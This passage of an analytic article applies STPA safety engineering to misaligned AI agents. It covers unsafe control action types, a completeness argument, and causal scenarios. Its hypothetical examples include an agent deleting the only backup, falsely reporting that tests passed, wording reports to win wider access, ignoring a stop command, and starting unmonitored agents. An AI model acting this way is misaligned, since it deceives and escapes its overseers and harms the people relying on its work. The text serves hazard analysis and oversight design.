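# Unsafe control action categories from STPA applied to misaligned AI agents

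## How STPA describes control and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding how a system could cause harm before it does so. It grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), engineers in aviation, defense and car manufacturing now use it widely. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. A command, or a missing command, that leads to danger in one of these ways is an unsafe control action (UCA).

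Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents, which are systems built on a trained model that carry out multi-step tasks by writing files, running programs and using other tools. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing frameworks for the risk of losing control of AI concentrate on misalignment, which is roughly a system's pursuit of a goal that nobody meant it to have. STPA's categories were developed for engineered systems involving valves, brakes and pilots. To judge how well they classify a misaligned agent's behavior, we need to know exactly what they mean, and that depends on STPA's view of why accidents happen.

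### From chains of failures to inadequate control

Older hazard analysis methods treat an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, gives the example of a pressure tank. Moisture corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under operating pressure, and flying fragments injure people or damage equipment. Analysts can look for a remedy at each link, such as a metal that does not corrode or a barrier around the tank. Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) traces this view to the domino model of the 1930s, in which one falling piece knocks over the next. She also finds it in the "Swiss cheese" model of 1990, in which an accident occurs when holes in successive layers of defense happen to line up.

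One problem with explaining accidents as chains of events is that the investigator decides what goes into the chain. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, uses the example of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot who wanted the radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, which used that letter for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of that link in the chain, including a skipped check in the cockpit, charts and computer databases that used different identifiers for the same beacon, and the lack of any worldwide standard for such databases. Each fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

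A deeper problem is that some accidents happen without any component failing. Leveson describes a computer that controlled a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged if any fault appeared in the plant. One day a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and held its settings. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the air. Every component, including the software, had worked as its designers specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

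Software makes such accidents more common, because it does not wear out or break at random. Leveson argues that it contributes to losses by doing what its developers intended in a system where that behavior is unsafe. Safety equipment can do the same. In 2014, an automatic protection system at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, closed as designed to keep liquid out of the exhaust gas system. This also trapped gas, and the pressure blew up the reactor.

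Leveson replaces the chain-of-events model with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory of accidents behind STPA. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing adequately enforced the constraints that keep a system safe. For the English reactor, the missing constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst flows, so the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Broken parts are one of several ways in which control can become inadequate.

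STPA's practical advantage over older methods is less settled than its theory. The handbook reports that in all the comparisons made up to 2018, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found, and many more. Leveson is more reserved in her own 2026 paper, where she writes that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, a leading older method, and that the published ones are methodologically weak. The comparison she trusts most involved a fertilizer plant, where an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement on a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The reactor case is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a search for component failures will not find an accident in which no component failed.

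### The control loop

STPA's basic diagram is the control loop. A *controller* is a person, organization, program or AI agent that makes decisions and gives commands to achieve a goal. Its commands are *control actions*, and whatever it acts on is the *controlled process*. *Feedback* is the information the controller gets back from that process.

The diagram shows two parts inside the controller. The *process model* holds the controller's beliefs about the thing it controls and the surroundings. The *control algorithm* is how the controller selects a command based on those beliefs. In a thermostat, the process model may be a single number, the measured room temperature, and the control algorithm may be a rule that switches on the heating below a set point. In a person, the process model is a mental picture, and training, procedures and experience shape the control algorithm. "Belief" is a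 technical term here, and for conventional software it can mean just the value of a stored variable.

A controller's process model can be wrong because its feedback is misleading. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, which also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this behavior, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the spacecraft was still 40 meters above the surface. Leveson recounts that in major accidents including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to open and saw an indication that it had, but the indicator showed only that power had reached the valve.

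Following the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, Leveson gives four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system and a way to find out the system's state. The goal does not have to be a good one, so a controller with a goal that its designers never intended can meet all four conditions and control the process competently.

Real systems contain many control loops, which an analyst arranges in a *control structure*, a model of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Controllers with more authority appear higher in the diagram. In the handbook's aviation example, air traffic control is at the top, followed by the flight crew, the aircraft's automation and the physical aircraft. Anything in the middle is both a controller and a controlled process. For example, the automation controls the brakes and engines, and the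 crew controls the automation.

### The four steps

With this vocabulary, the method runs as follows.

1. **Define losses and hazards.** A *loss* is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard. "Brake failure" is not, because it names one possible cause and would narrow the search too early.
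2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws the controllers, commands, feedback and controlled processes, starting with a few boxes and adding detail.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and looks for situations in which giving it, or not giving it, leads to a hazard from step one.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** A *loss scenario* is an account of causes. It explains why a controller might produce an unsafe control action, or why a correct command might never take effect.

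### The four types, worked on an aircraft's brakes

A UCA is a control action, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The handbook's main example is Autobrake, a function in an aircraft's brake control unit that applies the wheel brakes automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff. The crew arms it in advance, and it relies on feedback from sensors such as switches that detect weight on the wheels. Leveson and Thomas find UCAs of all four types for Brake, its only command in the example.

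| UCA type | Unsafe control action | Hazard it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Autobrake does not provide Brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the system | H-4.1: too little deceleration on landing |
| Provided unsafely | Autobrake provides Brake during a normal takeoff | H-4.3: deceleration after the decision speed; H-4.6: too little acceleration for takeoff |
| Wrong timing or order | Autobrake provides Brake too many seconds after touchdown | H-4.1: too little deceleration on landing |
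| Wrong duration | Autobrake stops providing Brake before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | H-4.1: too little deceleration on landing |

The decision speed is the point in a takeoff after which the crew can no longer safely abandon it.

A complete UCA has five parts, as the takeoff example shows. The source is the controller, Autobrake. The type is "provides", the control action is Brake, and the context is "during a normal takeoff". The link to hazards is the reference to H-4.3 and H-4.6. The context is the most important part because it specifies when the action is unsafe. If braking were dangerous in every situation, engineers would leave the command out of the design, so "Autobrake braking is unsafe" is incomplete without a context. "Autobrake provides Brake, resulting in a collision" is also incomplete, because it gives a consequence but not the situation that the designers need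 to guard against.

"Provided unsafely" covers commands that the controller should not have given at all, as well as commands of the right kind but in the wrong amount or direction. Examples of the latter include braking too weakly on landing and braking harder on one side, which can swing the aircraft toward other objects. Leveson and Thomas treat these kinds of error as subcategories and claim that the four types are provably complete.

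Timing and duration are easy to confuse. Wrong timing concerns when a command starts, while wrong duration applies only to a command that continues over time. If Brake is a continuous command, releasing the brakes too early is a duration problem. If an engineer instead designs Autobrake with separate Start Braking and Stop Braking commands, the same event is a timing problem, because Stop Braking was given too early. The analysis identifies the danger in both designs, but the label depends on how the analyst has written down the commands.

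Each UCA can be reversed to give a constraint on the controller. The late-braking UCA, for example, becomes the rule that Autobrake must provide Brake within a set number of seconds after touchdown. The handbook leaves the number as "TBD" because STPA supplies the form of the requirement and engineers must work out the value. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) offers a template for each type of UCA: the controller shall give the command in some situation, shall not give it in some other situation, shall give it within a time limit, or shall stop giving it within a time limit.

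### True context, worst case, no assumption of obedience

Three conventions govern how an analyst writes and reads UCAs, and all of them matter when the controller is an AI agent.

The context in a UCA states the true situation, whatever the controller believes. Leveson and Thomas accept "Autobrake provides Brake command during normal takeoff" but reject a version in which Autobrake brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing. That false belief is only one possible cause of the braking, and STPA identifies causes later, in step four. Including it in the UCA would hide other causes, such as a bad rule for choosing commands or an unsafe instruction from another controller. For AI agents, this convention lets an analyst record that an agent deleted a database while customers were still using it, without first determining whether the agent misunderstood the situation or had an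 unintended goal.

The analysis also assumes the worst case and ignores existing safeguards. An aircraft may have an independent manual braking system that lets the pilots bypass Autobrake. Autobrake's failure to brake on landing still goes on the list of UCAs, because the manual system might not work or might not be enough. No engineer would deliberately design Autobrake to skip braking because the pilots could step in. Similarly, an AI agent's dangerous command stays on the list even if the agent runs in a restricted environment and a person reviews its work. As a result, the list contains no estimate of how likely each UCA is. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their findings unranked, since estimating likelihood and severity would require operational data that AI developers do not publish.

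Leveson and Thomas distinguish a controller by its purposeful decisions toward a goal, usually made while supervising whatever lies below it. Control does not guarantee obedience. An arrow from air traffic control to the flight crew means that the design includes a channel for instructions and that air traffic control has the authority to use it, but pilots can still disregard an instruction, sometimes because the safety of the flight requires it. Influence alone does not amount to control either. A pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response on the ground without gaining any authority over air traffic control.

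A correct command that is not followed is therefore not a UCA of the sender. Step four covers it separately, as a command that the controlled process did not carry out. So an AI agent that ignores a stop command stays in the diagram below the person who sent the command.

### One AI agent, drawn twice

A *misaligned agent* is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal its developers or users did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who locate misalignment in goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, with Joe Carlsmith, who locates it in unintended behavior caused by problems with a system's objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. One cause it describes is the use of a poor proxy for the intended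 goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct.

In STPA, an unsafe control action describes what the controller does, and the controller's goal is one of the possible causes. A slightly misaligned agent may therefore never do anything hazardous, and an agent with exactly the intended goal may still delete the wrong files because its process model is out of date. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the lesson of the English reactor to AI by noting that the state of the system and its environment can produce an unsafe control action even when every component in the loop operates properly.

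Like the automation in an aircraft, an AI agent is both a controller and a controlled process in a control structure. Carlucci and colleagues model a coding agent used inside the company that developed it. The controllers in their diagram are a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The company's codebase, at the bottom, is the main controlled process. The engineer and the agent are also controlled processes, since each takes commands from above. The table shows the agent's two roles, with example commands and feedback.

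| | Agent as controller | Agent as controlled process |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the commands | The agent | The engineer and the oversight team |
| What the commands act on | Files, programs and other tools | The agent |
| Typical commands | Edit a file, run a test, delete a directory | Assign a task, refuse a permission, shut down the agent |
| Typical feedback | File contents, test results, error messages | The agent's reports, its code changes, activity logs |
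| Example of a UCA | The agent deletes a directory that holds the only copy of some data | The oversight team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful outputs |

In their own analysis, Carlucci and colleagues identify the late shutdown as a UCA and link it to the hazard that a company's safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of its deployed model.

A single incident can include unsafe control actions (UCAs) by both the agent and its oversight team. Suppose an agent starts to delete backups, and the team's shutdown command arrives ten minutes later, after the last backup is gone. Without knowing why the agent began deleting, the analyst can record one UCA for the agent, which provided a delete command when no other copy existed, and one for the team, which provided a shutdown command too late. The agent's UCA leads to a constraint on which files it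 may delete, and the team's leads to a limit on how long a shutdown may take.

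## Whether the four categories cover every unsafe action

The agent's delete command and the team's late shutdown both fit easily into the four categories. Leveson and Thomas claim that every other UCA will too, because the categories are "provably complete". If they are right, an analyst who asks the four questions about a command cannot miss any way that command could lead to a hazard. This would be valuable for AI agents, because developers cannot predict everything the agents will do. Leveson and Thomas do not give a proof, but Thomas's earlier work contains most of what a proof needs.

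### Two types behind the four

Thomas (2012) formally defined a UCA as a combination of a controller, a type, a control action and a context. The definition appeared in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, and Thomas (2013) developed it further in a doctoral dissertation with the same title. In both works the type has only two possible values, Provided and Not Provided. One UCA for a train is (door controller, Provided, open doors, train is moving). The context consists of conditions, each of which pairs a variable with a value, such as "train motion" with "moving". A combination counts as a UCA only if it can cause one of the hazards on the analyst's list.

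Thomas leaves timing and duration out of the types because he can express them as context. He rewrites "robotic arm captures space vehicle too early" as "captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on". Similarly, he describes a pilot who starts a passing maneuver "too late" as starting it after the clearance has expired. The rewritten versions are more useful to engineers because each specifies a condition they can design against.

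Thomas's procedure has one part for each type, the first for giving a command and the second for not giving it. He demonstrates it on an automatic train door controller with three hazards: the doors may close on a person, they may open when the train is moving or is not in a station, or passengers may be unable to get out in an emergency. For the command to open the doors, the analyst works as follows.

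1. Use the hazards to find the variables that matter, such as whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform.
2. Write out every combination of their values.
3. For each combination, decide whether opening the doors would lead to a hazard, and whether opening them too early or too late would.
4. Go through the combinations again, now also considering whether someone is in the doorway, and decide whether not opening the doors would lead to a hazard.

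The table condenses Thomas's results.

| Context | Opening the doors | Opening them too late | Not opening them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train moving, no emergency | Hazard | Hazard | No hazard |
| Train stopped, emergency | No hazard | Hazard | Hazard |
| Train stopped away from a platform, no emergency | Hazard | Hazard | No hazard |
| Train stopped at a platform, no emergency | No hazard | No hazard | Hazard if someone is in the doorway |

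A computer can generate every combination from lists of commands, variables and values. The result therefore contains every UCA that those lists allow, along with many harmless entries, which engineers then only have to cross out.

The procedure improved on unaided judgment. According to *An STPA Primer*, analysts who applied it to tables they had made earlier always found missing entries. It also exposed a gap in the categories. Early uses of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after the procedure had turned up new UCAs. Experience alone had not revealed the gap, which is a good reason to want a proof that the categories are complete.

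### Reconstructing the proof

The argument below is a reconstruction that starts from Thomas's two types. The comparison of signals is an addition to his work.

We can treat a command as a signal that is on while the controller is giving the command and off otherwise. Let a(t) be the actual signal at time t, equal to 1 when on and 0 when off. Let s(t) be a safe signal, one that would have avoided every listed hazard in the same circumstances.

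1. Suppose that the actual signal leads to a hazard. The safe signal, by definition, would not have done so.
2. If everything else is the same, the two signals must differ at some moment.
3. At that moment, either a(t) = 1 and s(t) = 0, or a(t) = 0 and s(t) = 1.
4. The command is therefore either on where it should be off, or off where it should be on.

These two cases match Thomas's Provided and Not Provided. They are exhaustive because a signal with only two values cannot differ from another in any other way. Timing and duration specify where in the signal the difference lies.

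| Description in STPA | How the actual signal differs from the safe one | Basic case |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Off throughout a period when it should be on | Off where it should be on |
| Provided unsafely | On during a period when it should stay off | On where it should be off |
| Too early | On before the safe signal starts | On where it should be off |
| Too late | Still off after the safe signal has started | Off where it should be on |
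| Stopped too soon | Off before the safe signal ends | Off where it should be on |
| Applied too long | Still on after the safe signal has ended | On where it should be off |

Wrong order works the same way. If the computer in the English chemical reactor opens the catalyst valve before the water valve, its catalyst command is on when it should be off, because no water is flowing yet.

Logically, then, STPA could manage with two types. Thomas keeps timing separate because he has found that analysts often consider more kinds of hazardous control, and identify more causes of accidents, when "too early" and "too late" have their own place in the table.

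The proof shows that every UCA fits at least one type, but a UCA can fit several because there is often more than one safe signal to compare it with. If an agent deletes a file five minutes before a backup finishes, it could have avoided the loss by waiting or by leaving the file alone. The deletion is therefore both too early, compared with waiting, and provided unsafely, compared with leaving the file alone. Thomas notes the same overlap in the train example, where opening the doors before the train has stopped is the same as opening them while it is in motion.

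In some situations, neither giving a command nor withholding it is safe. Thomas analyzes a valve in a nuclear power plant that operators close to contain a leak or a ruptured tube, although closing it also removes a route for cooling the reactor. He considers four variables with two values each, which gives 16 contexts. In seven of them, there is a leak or rupture and the backup cooling is inadequate, so both closing the valve and leaving it open lead to a hazard. The classification still works, because both basic cases apply at once. The Sandia report includes a formal check for such conflicts, which requires that if giving a command in some context leads to a hazard, withholding it in that context does not. When a design fails the check, engineers have to change something other than the controller's choice of command. For a train that is both moving and on fire, Thomas suggests giving passengers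 a way into the next car and making the brakes stop the train.

### Stop commands, amounts and text

The signal picture also explains why the duration type doesn't apply when a design has separate start and stop commands. Each of these commands occurs at an instant, so it has no duration, unlike a continuous command. If braking lasts too long, the Stop command was given too late or never given. In Thomas's summary tables for opening train doors and closing the reactor valve, the duration column contains only "N/A". He treats any command to stop a process as a control action that needs its own analysis.

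Many of an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, are discrete in this sense. Others start something that continues, such as a program that runs on a server until someone ends it. An analyst can safely ignore duration for "start program" only if "stop program" is also on the list of control actions. Otherwise, the analysis might not cover a program left running for a week.

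Commands with a setting complicate the proof. Autobrake decides how hard to brake as well as whether to brake, so its actual signal and the safe signal can both be on and still differ. Leveson and Thomas place this case under "provided unsafely", with subcategories for wrong amount and wrong direction. The categories cover it partly by definition, since they made "provided unsafely" broad enough to include every wrong setting. An analyst could also cover every wrong setting by treating each setting as a separate command. If autobrake braked gently when it should have braked hard, "brake gently" would be on when it should be off, and "brake hard" would be off when it should be on.

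The subcategories for amount and direction help an analyst find unsafe actions when the setting is a number. For an AI agent, the setting is often text, such as a message or a program's code. A program that overwrites customer records belongs under "provided unsafely", but asking whether an action is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction does not help an analyst think of it in advance.

### What an analyst must already know

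Thomas's procedure requires the analyst to first list the hazards, the controllers, the control actions available to each controller, the variables that matter to the hazards, and the values that each variable can take. The proof assumes the same information, since it compares signals for a command that someone has already named and evaluates them against hazards that someone has already chosen. *An STPA Primer* accordingly limits its claim for the procedure to "the conditions considered". Engineers may leave out a condition that matters or misjudge whether a command is unsafe in a given context.

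Thomas's simplified train example shows how easily an analyst can leave out a condition. His table for giving the open command has no column for a person in the doorway, and it lists late opening at a platform as harmless. His table for not giving the command includes that column, and there he counts doors that stay closed on a person as a hazard. Opening the doors late would leave that person trapped until they opened, so by his own reasoning late opening should be hazardous too. The two-part procedure does identify the danger under "not provided", but the entry for late opening is wrong because the first table omits the doorway variable.

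The primer advises analysts to keep the list of hazards short, preferably under ten entries, so that reviewers can spot omissions. But it says nobody can prove such a list complete, because there is no formal model of the whole system and how it will operate. The choice of hazards also determines what counts as unsafe. In the train example, keeping the doors closed at a routine stop with nobody in the doorway is not a UCA, because inconvenience to passengers is not on the list.

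Some of these lists are harder to complete for a *learned controller*, one whose way of choosing actions comes from training rather than from a written specification. The list of hazards is probably affected least. "Confidential data leaves the company's control" describes a state the company wants to avoid, and it remains a good description whatever the agent does to cause it. If an analyst identifies an alarming action that fits no listed hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise considering a new hazard or revising the existing ones. The lists of commands, contexts and controllers are harder to fix in advance, for example when a coding agent can edit files, run anything in a terminal, send messages and start other programs.

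### Actions that nobody listed

Thomas's door controller has four commands: open doors, stop opening doors, close doors and stop closing doors. An agent with a terminal can be described as having a single command, which is to run a piece of text, or as having as many commands as there are programs it could write. If an analyst lists "edit a file", "run a test" and "delete a directory", and the agent then copies data to an outside server, no row in the table covers that action. Asking the four questions about each listed command will not reveal it.

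STPA addresses this by describing commands more broadly. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an action such as a climb maneuver instead of every button, switch and lever in the cockpit. For a coding agent, an analyst could list effects, such as deleting data, sending data outside the company or changing who has access to a system. "Send data outside the company" covers the copy to the server, whichever program the agent used to make it.

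Listing commands by effect makes the list much more robust, but the resulting constraints are less specific. A single command called "act" would cover everything an agent could do, but its only UCA of the "provided unsafely" type would be that the agent acts when its action leads to a hazard, which is true but useless to an engineer. Narrower commands lead to more useful constraints, but each time the analyst divides a broad command, the narrower ones may miss some effect. Listing by effect is a reasonable compromise, though its coverage still depends on someone having thought of the effect.

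### Harm from a sequence of safe steps

An agent might read a customer's file to fix a bug, copy part of it into a test, and later publish the test with the rest of the code. Company rules may permit reading files, writing tests and publishing code, but the sequence exposes the customer's data. At first sight, examining each command on its own could not reveal this kind of unsafe behavior.

Leveson and Thomas account for sequences of actions through context, which can include previous actions as well as the state of the system. For example, a command to publish code is an unsafe control action when the code contains customer data. Context also covers harm that builds up gradually. If each of a hundred small purchases is acceptable but the total is not, the context of the unsafe purchase is that the agent has already reached its spending limit. Sequences therefore do not refute the proof that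 the four categories are complete, provided that the context can describe whatever earlier steps made the last one dangerous.

The difficulty is knowing which variables to include. An agent with ten possible commands can arrange them into 100,000 five-step sequences, too many to examine one by one. Thomas's variables reduce this work because a single variable, such as whether the code contains customer data, covers every sequence that could have put the data there. He expands the train example to ten sensor readings, which would give 1,024 combinations with two values each, and uses software to reduce the table to a form that people can check. But a person still has to supply the variables. The three hazards suggest most of them for a train door, while for a coding agent the important variable might be whether a colleague is using a database, whether a password also opens another system,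 or whether a file is the only copy.

Thomas also uses the contexts to check a design. A controller can avoid a hazardous context only if it can detect that context, so every variable in the UCAs should also appear in the controller's process model, which represents the system it controls. Engineers can check this for a door controller by reading its specification, but a learned controller does not come with a list of its variables.

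### Influence through reports

Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed when several failed, and an engineer releases the code. The report travels upward in the control structure, so it is feedback. The UCA is the engineer's release command, provided when the code was faulty. An analyst who searches only the agent's commands will miss the false report.

The agent's false test report should appear in the next step, when the analyst looks for causes. Leveson and Thomas argue that, because of this step, mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference to the results. An analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will miss it when looking for UCAs, but will reach the same scenarios when looking for causes and asking what happens if that feedback is missing or late. Thomas also applies the four types to feedback. A controller may not receive feedback it needs, may receive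 incorrect feedback (such as the agent's false test report), may receive correct feedback at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may receive continuous feedback for too short or too long a time.

Any command that leads to a hazard can be "provided unsafely", even if it contains no error, but Thomas's corresponding type for feedback requires the information to be incorrect. An agent could write an accurate report that omits nothing important but presents the facts in an order and tone that lead a tired engineer to grant it more access. Widening the type to "feedback provided that leads to a hazard" would cover this case.

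An agent that words its reports to obtain wider permissions blurs the distinction between control and feedback. It tries to influence the engineer's behavior, as a controller would, but has no authority over the engineer. An analyst can still treat the report as feedback and examine it, as long as the diagram includes the channel. If the agent posts a message somewhere nobody expected, the diagram has no arrow for it, so the analyst has nothing to examine when searching for UCAs or their causes.

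### New controllers

Thomas's procedure examines each controller in a fixed set, but a coding agent can add controllers while it works. It may start a second agent to handle part of a task, or write a script that deletes old files every night. The script counts as a controller in STPA because it makes decisions and gives commands, but it did not exist when the analyst drew the control structure.

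STPA can handle part of this problem well. "Start another agent" is a command, so the analyst can add it to the list, with UCAs such as starting an agent that has permission to delete files when nobody is monitoring it. The analyst can also draw one box for "any program the agent starts" and assume that it can do whatever the original agent can do. For anything else, Leveson and Thomas rely on iteration. An analysis may begin with an incomplete control structure, which engineers refine as they develop the system.

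Repeating the analysis works well when only engineers change the design. But an agent may start a new controller between analyses, and that controller may finish its work before anyone updates the control structure diagram. Developers can avoid this by restricting what the agent can start, so that the software enforces a fixed list of controllers and the analysis can rely on it.

The same remedy applies to commands. Once "delete data" is on the list, the two basic cases cover every way in which giving or withholding that command could be unsafe, but they don't ensure that the list includes every command that matters. Thomas wrote that controllers and control actions are not difficult to identify, because the control structure already describes them, and that hazardous contexts are more challenging. That is a fair description of a train door, but when an agent has an unrestricted terminal,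 compiling the list of commands is a large part of the hazard analysis, and the four types don't help with it. A developer who replaces the terminal with a small set of narrow tools makes the list short and reliable, but gives up some of the flexibility that makes the agent useful.

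## Why unsafe control actions occur: wrong beliefs, wrong goals and commands that fail

Once analysts have a list of UCAs, they use STPA's fourth step to work out why a controller would produce them. The same UCA can have several causes, and fixing one may not fix another. An AI agent that deletes a dataset its company still needs may have misread a label, followed a bad instruction or pursued a goal nobody meant it to have. STPA has clear headings for the first two causes, but none for an unintended goal.

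### The four causes of a UCA

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely. The simplest is physical failure. If the computer that runs Autobrake breaks or loses power during a landing, it sends no brake command.

An inadequate control algorithm is another cause. The designers may have specified a bad rule, the programmers may have implemented a good rule badly, or a rule that once worked may no longer suit the system. In a human example from Leveson and Thomas, a flight crew sees a fault warning for the brake unit but leaves the unit on because the operating procedures did not include an instruction to switch it off.

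A controller may also act unsafely because another controller told it to. The analyst should already have found that instruction among the other controller's UCAs, and then looks for why that controller gave it.

The remaining cause is an inadequate process model, which means that the controller's beliefs do not match reality. This can happen in four ways, shown here for an agent that cleans up a company's storage:

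1. The controller receives incorrect feedback. The data catalog lists a dataset as abandoned, although a team uses it every day.
2. The controller receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it. The catalog marks the dataset "in use", and the agent takes the label to refer to an older version.
3. The controller does not receive feedback when it needs it. A team starts using the dataset an hour after the agent last checked.
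4. The necessary feedback does not exist. The catalog has no field that shows whether there is another copy.

Aircraft have the same problems. Wheel speed signals can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, and Autobrake may register the aircraft as stopped. On a wet runway the wheels may slide instead of turning, so Autobrake does not receive the touchdown signal in time.

The four causes overlap. According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw in control algorithms is to assume that earlier commands worked. For example, Autobrake might send no brake command because it assumes that the aircraft is already braking, which is also a false belief about the brakes. The overlap matters little for Autobrake, because an engineer can read the code and correct whichever part is wrong. A learned controller has no separate, labeled components for beliefs and rules, so an analyst has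 to infer from its behavior which of them is at fault.

### Correct commands that fail

A hazard can also arise when the controller acts correctly. Autobrake may send the brake command at the correct moment, but a wiring error stops it from reaching the brakes. The command may arrive but have no effect because someone has switched the wheels to a different braking mode. Or the brakes may engage fully, but the aircraft keeps sliding on a wet runway. These failures are not UCAs. Leveson and Thomas divide them into commands that the system did not execute and commands that it executed improperly.

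*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives a more formal procedure for both kinds of explanation. It divides the control loop into four parts and defines a class of scenario for each, which an analyst can phrase as a question. The table applies these four classes to the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut off the descent engines while the lander was still in the air.

| Part of the loop | Question | Mars Polar Lander |
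|---|---|---|
| Controller | Why would the controller give an unsafe command when its feedback correctly shows the situation? | The software shuts off the engines although the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air |
| Feedback | Why would the feedback fail to show the true situation? | The touchdown input does not show that the lander is in the air |
| Control path | If the controller does not give the unsafe command, why would the process receive it anyway? | The software gives no shutdown command, but the lander receives one |
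| Controlled process | If the process receives no unsafe command, why would it behave as if it had? | The engines stop without a shutdown command |

For a missing command, the analyst asks whether the control path or the process could fail even when the controller sends the command. An overseer's stop command may never reach the agent, or the agent may receive it and carry on. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, combines the four classes with the four UCA types, giving the analyst sixteen templates to fill in for each command.

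The classes are useful because they lead to different repairs. Examining the controller suggests that the software must never shut off the engines without an active landing signal, a rule Thomas notes was missing from the real software. Examining the feedback raises the question of why the touchdown sensor reported a landing. If it worked as specified, it must have detected strong vibration, so the analyst asks engineers what could shake the legs in flight. They might name the legs unfolding or the parachute opening. Possible repairs are to filter out brief signals or add a radar altimeter.

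Thomas lists fourteen applications of the scheme, in fields including aviation, nuclear power and software, and reports that every one found important scenarios that earlier work had missed. He also concedes that the scheme has more rules than the older procedure and takes longer to teach. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group that spent the same extra time on the older procedure, because a second search by almost any method is likely to find something new.

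### Where an unintended goal fits

STPA defines controllers by their pursuit of goals, but its four causes of a UCA don't include a wrong goal. This omission is reasonable for conventional equipment. Autobrake's goal is whatever its designers wrote down, so a mistaken goal would appear as a flaw in the specified algorithm, and an engineer could find it by reading the specification. But training can give an AI agent a goal that isn't written in any document.

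Thomas comes closest to filling the gap. He lists common reasons why a controller might act unsafely on correct information. The first is "responsibilities", and his example is desired end states. Responsibilities may be fixed in the design, selected during operation (for instance by a command from outside), or adaptive, meaning that the controller develops and changes them itself. An adaptive responsibility is close to an unintended goal. The word "responsibility" is awkward here, since people normally assign responsibilities, but an analyst who follows the list will at least ask what end state the controller was working toward.

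An analyst who uses only the four standard causes could treat the goal as a flaw in the agent's control algorithm. The subheadings fit well, because developers may have specified the wrong objective for training, or specified the right one and obtained an agent that pursues something else. However, this classification does not distinguish an agent that chooses actions badly from one that chooses them well for the wrong purpose. For example, an agent whose goal is to free disk space may be excellent at selecting actions that do so, and improving its planning would only make it delete more.

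The analysis can also treat the agent's wrong goal as a false belief held by the overseer, the person or team with authority over the agent. The overseer believes that the agent pursues the intended goal, and therefore deploys it, widens its access or leaves it running. Those commands are then the UCAs, and the natural remedies are better evaluation and monitoring. But correcting the overseer's belief does not change the agent. If a manager learns the truth and keeps the agent running because it saves money, the hazard remains even though the manager's process model is accurate.

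Finally, the analyst can treat the agent as a controlled process that does not respond as expected. This approach suits an agent that receives a stop command and continues, and it points to remedies that do not need the agent's cooperation, such as withdrawing its credentials. It does not suit an agent that nobody has told to stop, because that agent has no command to disobey.

The three placements are compatible because each explains a different event: the agent's deletion, the overseer's decision to deploy the agent, and the failure of a stop command. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against listing single causes, because accidents often have several causes acting together. A good analysis would record the unintended goal as a cause of the agent's own UCAs and trace how the same goal gives the overseer false beliefs or makes the overseer's commands fail.

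### Misalignment in a loop with a human controller

Steve Barrett and colleagues worked out two of these placements in detail in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025). They analyze a single control loop in which a human controller sends commands through an actuator to a controlled process that contains an AI system, and receives feedback through a sensor. They consider only the period when the system is operating, and they leave out AI systems that act as controllers, people who use AI to help them control something else, interactions between AI agents, and malicious humans. They also do not analyze the layers of management and regulation above the controller, except for the safety rules those layers supply.

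In this analysis, the controller is always a human and never the AI system, so only humans take unsafe control actions. An agent's unintended goal therefore cannot be classed as a flaw in the agent's control algorithm, and Barrett and colleagues instead list three well-known forms of misalignment under the human controller's false beliefs.

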